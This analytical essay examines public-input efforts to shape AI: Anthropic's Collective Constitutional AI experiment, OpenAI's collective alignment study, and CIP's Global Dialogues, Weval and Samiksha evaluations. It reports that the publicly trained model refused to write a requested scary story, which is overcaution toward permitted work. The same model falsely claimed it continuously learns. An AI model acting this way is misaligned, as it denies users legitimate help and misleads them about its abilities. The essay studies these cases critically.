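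### The claim that the public's model was fairer

According to a published summary of her 2024 TED talk, Siddarth said that the chatbot trained with the public was fairer than models created by researchers. That is accurate if "fairer" means less prone to stereotypes on BBQ, but it would be an overstatement as a general claim, since the difference in bias was small and the models were otherwise about equal. In a longer summary, she describes the public's model as having outperformed those of experts, which the other results do not support. The talk's published description also refers to "one of the world's most powerful AI models", but Anthropic trained smaller models, the size of Claude Instant, to save time and computing power.

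It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the public. The two lists of principles differed in wording, length and emphasis as well as in who wrote them. Several of the public's principles are about giving unbiased, factual answers, which is close to what earns a good score on BBQ. The same principles written by a company employee would have produced the same model. The public contributed the choice of emphasis. Participants included accessibility, which Anthropic's staff had left out. This fits Siddarth's view that a small group misses things that other people know, though one omission is weak evidence. Anthropic also trained only one model on each list, so nobody knows how much the bias scores would vary between two runs on the same principles.

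Siddarth also stressed in the talk how little the participants disagreed. The votes support her, since the shares agreeing and disagreeing with the median statement were 75 percentage points apart. But much of that agreement was easy to get, because few people will vote against an AI that is honest or respectful. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may accept a broad principle but disagree about how to apply it.

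Huang and colleagues' own examples show how much depends on the way the principles are applied. One public principle favours the answer that is "least scary". When the researchers asked the public model for a very scary story about death, it refused, while the comparison model wrote one. People who voted for a less scary AI probably did not mean to ban scary stories. Another principle favours answers that show learning from mistakes. Asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied that it was designed to "continuously learn and improve", and that more data made it smarter. The comparison model correctly said that it could not learn in this way. The researchers present both of the public model's answers as signs that it followed its principles, but the second is hard to reconcile with the many principles about honesty.

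Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares this problem to that of judges, who must draw on further values to apply general rules to cases that lawmakers did not foresee. In the experiment, the grader model filled the judge's role, and the public had no say in how it applied their principles.

The experiment showed that researchers can collect principles from a large group of strangers and train a model on them with no measurable loss of ability. Before 2023, it was reasonable to suspect that amateur principles would make a model worse. In *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) counted the project as a success but said it was more excited about the process than about the model. The results do not extend to much larger models or to other countries. They also provide no evidence about legitimacy, because the researchers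 reported no measure of whether participants, or anyone else, thought it was legitimate to govern a chatbot by these principles.

### Who made the choices

The public wrote the statements, but the researchers made most of the other choices, including the question, the filter, the cut-off and the final wording. Huang and colleagues answer that somebody has to make such choices, and that they made theirs openly. They published the anonymised votes and their code, had several people merge statements independently, and changed the wording as little as they could. They also cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that people can accept principles they dislike if the procedure was fair. Every participant had the same chance to propose statements and vote, but participants never approved the final list.

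Anthropic's team was unsure whether it should have removed duplicates, since keeping them might have reflected majority opinion better. It also used the same prompts to train both models, which it calls "likely a mistake", because there may have been no prompts relevant to some of the public's principles. That error would tend to hide differences between the models, so a better-designed experiment might have found larger ones.

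A second objection is that a rule requiring agreement across groups discards minority views. Huang and colleagues chose the rule partly to prevent this, since it stops the larger cluster from outvoting the smaller. But it protects only groups that Polis can detect from votes. Deaf people, for example, might be spread across both clusters and have no weight as a group in either. The disability principle survived because most other people supported it too. By contrast, none of the 75 principles mentions non-Western perspectives, although one of the starting statements was about respecting them. Anthropic's own list has several principles about such perspectives. To protect privacy, the researchers did not break down the votes by demographic group, so their results cannot show whose concerns were left out.

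The rule also excludes the hardest questions. Participants voted on two statements, one that the AI should put the common good above individual rights and another that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither won enough support in both clusters, so the constitution doesn't address the conflict, although a chatbot still has to respond when a user asks about compulsory vaccination. Huang and colleagues concede that they left trade-offs between principles to the model, and that these need "much more human input and care".

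Discussion might have helped with such conflicts, but participants only voted and wrote statements. The Knight First Amendment Institute warns that AI engineers tend to prefer efficient ways of adding up beliefs people already hold, and this exercise used such a method. Huang and colleagues agree that letting participants deliberate could have made the public's input more considered.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI did next

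The instructions told participants that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". Their part turned out to be small. Anthropic added only one of the experiment's principles, on disability, to its commercial chatbot's rules, with the Claude 3 models of 2024. Huang and colleagues had said that their method did not cover governance decisions and warned that it could distract from them. This is a fair defence of the paper, but it does not answer the usual objection to voluntary consultation.

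Fortune (2026) describes Anthropic's later constitution, of January 2026, as a move away from training on a simple list of principles. It runs to 84 pages, according to Mor, Abend and colleagues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, and explains the reasons behind its values. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic calls the document the "final authority" on its vision for Claude and says it wrote mainly for the model itself to read. Willison (2026) noted in *Claude's new constitution* that two of the fifteen outside reviewers were Catholic clergy.

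The new format makes the 2023 method harder to use. A participant's sentence could become an item on a list with a few words changed, but it has no obvious place in a long argument. An assembly could still comment on a draft or settle particular disputes in it. Anthropic still asks people what they want. In March 2026 it published a study of nearly 81,000 Claude users, and according to its *Societal Impacts* page, the team's findings inform changes to Claude's behaviour. That group is far larger than the one in the experiment, but its members are customers and did not vote on any rule.

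OpenAI went further in one respect, using public input to amend its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, ranked four possible answers to each of several sensitive prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and found that people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model turned these disagreements into proposed amendments. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and set others aside.

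These people therefore influenced the rules for OpenAI's actual products, and in more than one place. Judging concrete answers also avoided some of the vagueness of the 2023 principles, because participants could see how a rule would change a particular reply. But they had less control over the text than the 2023 participants did. They did not read the Model Spec or write rules for it, OpenAI chose the prompts, and nobody asked them whether the amendments reflected what they meant. OpenAI lists that last point as a limitation of the study, along with the requirement that participants read English. It also says that public proposals are less likely to succeed the higher they reach in the Model Spec's order of authority.

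### A constitution that companies would have to use

*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) proposes taking the final say away from companies. Citizens would draft an AI constitution through assemblies, hearings and online consultation, and the law would require developers, or give them strong incentives, to use it in training every frontier model that operates in the country. The system would include special AI courts. Abiri thinks a constitution written by a company can make a model's general rules easier to inspect but cannot give them authority, because authority comes from a political community arguing over its own principles. A one-off sample of 1,002 people who never met is not such a community either.

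This would answer the complaint about voluntary consultation more fully than anything CIP and Anthropic tried. It would also make every weakness in their experiment more serious, because a badly chosen cut-off or a careless rewording would affect all the leading chatbots in a country at once, and people who disliked the result could not switch to a rival with different principles.

Abiri presents the proposal as a thought experiment and assumes that Constitutional AI does what its developers claim. The 2023 project only partly supports that assumption. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether a model obeyed its constitution, and a court would need one before it could find a company in breach. Anthropic also reports that the team might not have managed the training without close help from the method's inventors. For now, a public body that wanted to check the work would depend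 on the expertise of the companies it was supposed to control.

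## What public dialogues and local tests of AI have shown

Checking a company's model requires knowing what the public expects of it and how it behaves where people use it, and CIP has worked on both. At its 2023 alignment assembly on the risks of AI, participants ranked overreliance on systems that people do not understand as the top risk. Developers could easily miss this risk if they tested only the model, because it depends on what users do with the answers.

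### How Global Dialogues works

CIP now asks such questions through Global Dialogues, which it launched in February 2025. Each round involves about 1,000 people from Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in research. *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), published on Prolific's site, describes how they are chosen. Prolific sets regional quotas to match the world's population, so a region with 8.5% of the world's people supplies 8.5% of the sample. Where it has plenty of participants, it also balances them by sex and country. Elsewhere it fills a region's places on a first-come, first-served basis, so one well-connected country could take most of them.

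Software and human reviewers translate the questions into seven languages. Participants spend about half an hour on Remesh, a platform where they write answers in their own words and vote on other people's, which the software translates. Remesh's algorithm uses the votes to rank the answers by how widely people agree with them. CIP publishes the data, so outsiders can recalculate the percentages, but the algorithm is proprietary. Voting shows people some views they might not have met, but a half-hour session involves much less deliberation than an assembly that hears experts and argues for several days.

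The Collective Intelligence Project's (CIP) review of 2025 reports six dialogues that year, with over 10,000 participants in more than 70 countries. Its summary of the same year's data, *How the World Lives with AI*, reports seven rounds and more than 6,000 people. The smaller total fits better with the samples of 986 to 1,065 people a round listed in CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*. The larger total may include CIP's other exercises.

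The Collective Intelligence Project's review also calls Global Dialogues the world's most representative signal of what people want from AI. The organization was more careful when it published the ninth round in 2026, warning that the round was not a nationally representative poll, that it reached only people with reliable internet access, and that 67% of participants were under 35. The 1,103 participants came from 69 countries, an average of 16 per country. By contrast, UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* interviewed about 1,000 people in each country, mostly by telephone. Global Dialogues can suggest how large regions differ, but its national samples are too small to show what Kenyans or Peruvians think. It probably also overstates enthusiasm for AI, because its participants earn money through a research website and such people tend to be comfortable with software.

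Even a rough sample can reveal disagreements that a developer should know about. Siddarth gives the example of relationships between people and AI, which she says religious participants opposed much more strongly than others did. In the 2025 data, 54% thought AI companions were acceptable for lonely people, but only 17% accepted AI romantic partners. Zarinah Agnew, CIP's research director, reports that participants in Arabic-speaking regions flatly rejected the idea that AI might be conscious, while those in southern Europe were open to it. Siddarth concludes that different places should be able to have different policies. The survey supports her by showing that one rule would offend many people, but it can't show where to draw the boundaries or who within a country should choose its policy.

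### The 58% who seemed to prefer AI to politicians

The Collective Intelligence Project's (CIP) review of 2025 reports that 58% of participants agreed AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives, but the figure is almost certainly a mistake. It would be the most awkward result for Siddarth, because a campaign to give people more say looks misplaced if most of them would rather have a machine decide. CIP's *How the World Lives with AI* gives 37% for that question and 58% for a different one, about trust. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* separates the two questions in the same way in its account of the fourth round.

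| Statement | Round | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Trust their chatbot to act in their best interests | 4 (2025) | 58% |
| Trust elected officials to do so | 4 (2025) | 28% |
| Agree AI could make better decisions for them than government representatives | 4 (2025) | 38% |
| Agree with the same statement | 9 (2026) | 36.6% |
| Would most like an AI to make community decisions on their behalf | 9 (2026) | 3.7% |

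CIP's statement that 58% of people trust chatbots more than elected representatives is also easy to misread, because some participants presumably trusted both. The fourth-round totals show only that between 30% and 58% trusted their chatbot but not officials. The comparison also favours the chatbot, because people choose which one they use, while many will have voted against the politician who represents them.

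A looser version of the claim has spread more widely. In *A global snapshot*, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) said that the global public "consistently reported" that AI could make better decisions, and that agreement had risen slightly each round. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Andrew Sorota then wrote in the New York Times that people believed this (*This Is No Way to Rule a Country*). But fewer than half of participants agreed with the statement in every round for which CIP has given a figure, and the small rise had disappeared by the ninth round.

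More than a third is still a lot of people, but the statement compares AI only with politicians and does not specify which decisions AI would make or whether anyone could overrule it. When CIP asked in the ninth round how people would most like their community to make decisions, 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. Only 8.4% wanted another person to decide for them, and even fewer wanted an AI to do it. 70.6% said AI should never set a criminal sentence, even if it decides more accurately than humans. Nearly half said a main obstacle to having a say was that their view would not change anything.

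These answers suggest distrust of present institutions more than a wish for rule by AI. That supports Siddarth's case, since she thinks those institutions serve people badly, but the survey can't show that people would use new ones. About 77% said they would be more likely to take part if they had an AI report on how a community decision would affect their household. But saying so takes no effort, and Siddarth admits that most people do not enjoy taking part.

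Siddarth would face a harder problem if her own organisation's surveys showed that the public did want to hand over power. In the 2025 dialogues, 28% agreed that an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. If a majority ever agreed, someone who believed only in doing what people ask would have to accept that answer. Siddarth has grounds to resist it on principle, because she also values democracy as a limit on power, and people who give power away may not be able to take it back.

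### Agreement about political bias

CIP also tried to find out what Americans mean by a politically unbiased chatbot. According to CIP's review, about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives helped produce 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging the answers. CIP reports that the groups reached over 70% consensus on what counts as bias and shared the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

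This goes further than collecting principles because the criteria come with prompts to apply them to. However, CIP's review does not explain whether the 70% agreement refers to people, criteria or something else. A conservative and a liberal can also both demand neutrality but disagree about whether a particular answer on abortion is neutral. The two principles can conflict when the evidence on a disputed question favours one party.

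Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) argues that true political neutrality is impossible but that developers can approximate it. It calls for research into which approximations users value, and an exercise like CIP's can help with that research. Siddarth similarly claims only that such surveys can arrive at a good version of what most Americans will think is unbiased. A chatbot that most Americans consider unbiased could still repeat an error that both parties believe.

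### How a local concern becomes a test

Surveys record what people expect of AI, but developers also need to know when a model fails to meet those expectations. In *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals*, Siddarth argues that clever people in a few places cannot write good tests for every use of AI. One of her examples is a domestic violence support network in Mexico, which needs to know whether a system can sustain sensitive counselling in Spanish. She proposes letting such groups write the tests themselves.

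The Collective Intelligence Project built Weval so that people can write their own tests of AI models. Its *Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations* describes a hypothetical doctor in Mumbai whose chatbot blames a healthy patient's joint pain on malnutrition and poor sanitation. On Weval, she could describe cases from her clinic and list what a competent answer would include. According to Weval's documentation, the platform sends a user's prompts to several models. Other AI models, two by default, grade each answer against each criterion on a five-point scale from 0 to 1. The platform averages the scores across prompts, and users can give some prompts more weight.

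CIP tried this with Factum, a Sri Lankan organisation, and local civil society groups before the country's 2025 local elections. For example, a voter who has lost her national identity card a week before polling day might ask a chatbot what to do. A test might require the answer to name the office that issues replacements, list the papers she needs and explain whether she can vote in the meantime. If the judges scored these 1, 0.5 and 0, the answer would average 0.5. An answer that only told her to contact the authorities would score lower. CIP found that most models gave generic, irrelevant replies to practical civic questions, often even when the prompt included local context.

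The Sri Lankan groups had less control over this test than the idea suggests. Weval's *A Platform to Build and Share AI Evaluations* credits Factum with the original questions for its Sri Lanka test, which covers lost identity cards, voting, health and the civil war. But Gemini Deep Research, a Google AI tool, assembled the marking criteria from a collection of research. AI judges do the marking by default, and the Collective Intelligence Project's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* reports that such judges have hidden biases that common ways of wording their instructions do not remove. One of Weval's two default judges is an open model from OpenAI, whose products Weval also tests. A second judge from another developer helps, but both may lack the same knowledge, and Sri Lankan election procedure is a likely gap.

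Independent work supports the general finding. Democracy Reporting International's *Biased by Design?* examined four chatbots in Sinhala, Tamil and English during the same elections. All four gave inaccurate and outdated information about the main candidates, often naming people from past elections. The report also found partisan content in 37.5% of Tamil answers and rated 87.5% of Sinhala answers unbiased. Both percentages are multiples of one eighth, so they may be based on very few answers.

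Democracy Reporting International also notes that the Election Commission's website had no up-to-date list of candidates at the time. Sri Lankan officials therefore had to fix part of the problem, which a low score alone would not have shown. The study is also slight evidence against the claim that communities must write their own tests, since an international organisation found serious failures with an ordinary research project. But it had to look in Sri Lanka to find them, and the need to test locally is the part of Siddarth's argument that the evidence supports best.

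### Human graders in India and digital twins

Samiksha, CIP's project in India with Microsoft Research and the data company Karya, relies much more on people. Karya's workers across the country, who are paid per task, write questions about health, farming, education and law, and grade the models' answers for accuracy, safety, usefulness, clarity and local relevance. CIP says the project had over 25,000 queries in 11 languages and more than 100,000 manual evaluations by the end of 2025.

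Human grading avoids the weakness of AI judges. A farmer can recognise advice that makes no sense for the local soil but may not notice a wrong dose in a medical answer. CIP says it combines local contributions with expert oversight. In a separate project on maternal and reproductive health, the Indian research group SimPPL had 20 medical professionals review the questions before it tested models in three languages. CIP's review describes the size of Samiksha in detail but gives no scores, so it does not show how often the models failed or which did best.

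Tests of this kind are better at showing that a failure exists than at showing how common it is, because an author may reasonably choose the questions that worry people most. A model that fails half of a set of difficult legal questions does not necessarily give bad advice to half of the people who ask it for legal help.

CIP also tests "digital twins", AI models that stand in for a person or a group. In these tests, a model receives a description of a group and a question from Global Dialogues, then predicts how the group answered. If 70% of rural women in a region said that an AI should ask permission before spending money, and the model predicts 40%, it has misrepresented them by 30 points. Agnew describes this as early work on finding out which communities AI systems misrepresent. This matters for Siddarth's hopes for personal agents because an agent that misjudges people from a region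 may bargain badly for them.

The weakness is in the data used to score the models. Agnew calls the Global Dialogues data "ground truth", but the participants are young, urban and online. A model could score well by imitating a country's English-speaking students while missing the views of its farmers. Small groups also add random error. Even a random sample of 40 people could easily be off by 15 percentage points. And a personal agent would serve individuals, but a model that predicts a group correctly can still be wrong about most of the people in it.

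### Effects on laws, purchases and models

Nobody who answered a survey or wrote a test could stop a company from releasing a model, so any effect depends on a company or government choosing to use the results. CIP says in its review that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used Global Dialogues to test their assumptions and plan evaluations. CIP also says that governments in Asia, Europe and Africa drew on the findings in advisory reports and plans for buying AI, and that Weval influenced how companies adjusted and released models.

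CIP does not identify a changed model, a delayed release or a contract that a ministry refused to sign. Outside accounts offer more evidence of interest in the data than of its influence. Banks writes that AI laboratories use the data to check whether models match public values, but Prolific supplies the participants and has an interest in the project's success. OpenAI hosted an event for a CIP competition based on the data, and one of its research scientists was a judge. CIP's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* says that the sixth round was informing a Stanford-led forum on AI agents with Meta, PayPal and others. In that round, about eight in ten people preferred agents that ask before acting in high-stakes settings, even if asking made the agents slower. It would be much better evidence if a company changed an agent's default settings and cited this result. The clearest product change so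 far is the disability principle that Anthropic took from the 2023 experiment.

The strongest claim that a public dialogue led to legislation comes from Taiwan. In 2024 its digital ministry, which had worked with CIP on alignment assemblies, convened several hundred citizens online to discuss information integrity, including scam advertisements that used deepfakes of well-known people. Later that year the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires online platforms to verify their advertisers. Audrey Tang, the digital minister when the assembly met, has presented the law as a result of the assembly. Tang has since represented CIP at a conference, so this account is not independent.

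The timing is consistent with the assembly having influenced the law, and Taiwan's government had more reason to listen than a private company would have, because it had organised the assembly itself. But a government facing a wave of scams had good reasons to pass such a law anyway. To show that the assembly changed the law, someone would need to compare the bill before and after it, or find officials who changed their minds. The assembly may also have made it easier to pass a law that officials already wanted.

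### CIP's funders and partners

CIP's 2025 review lists six institutional funders, including Google.org, the Omidyar Network and the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. These funders have very different views of the industry, but the review gives no amounts, so readers can't tell how much CIP depends on any one of them. CIP's partners include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft Research and Mistral AI. Anthropic is also a partner in CIP's tests of legal and agricultural AI in India, and its own models could be among those tested.

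CIP has published results that its partners would not like. *How the World Lives with AI* reports that only about 34% of people trust AI companies, compared with 55% who trust chatbots. The gap may be partly due to wording, because CIP asked whether companies do what is right but asked whether chatbots act in people's best interests. CIP's criticism of AI judges also undermines its own platform. Anyone can download the Global Dialogues data and freely copy the tests in Weval's public library, so a sceptic could rerun the tests with different judges.

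Openness does less to protect the choice of questions. On its *Global Dialogues* page, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) invites AI companies, among others, to submit questions and to work with it on whole dialogues about decisions they face. This makes it more likely that someone will use the answers, but it also lets a company ask the public how an agent should request permission to spend money without asking whether the company should release the agent at all. CIP could make such omissions easier to detect by publishing who proposed each question and which proposals it rejected.
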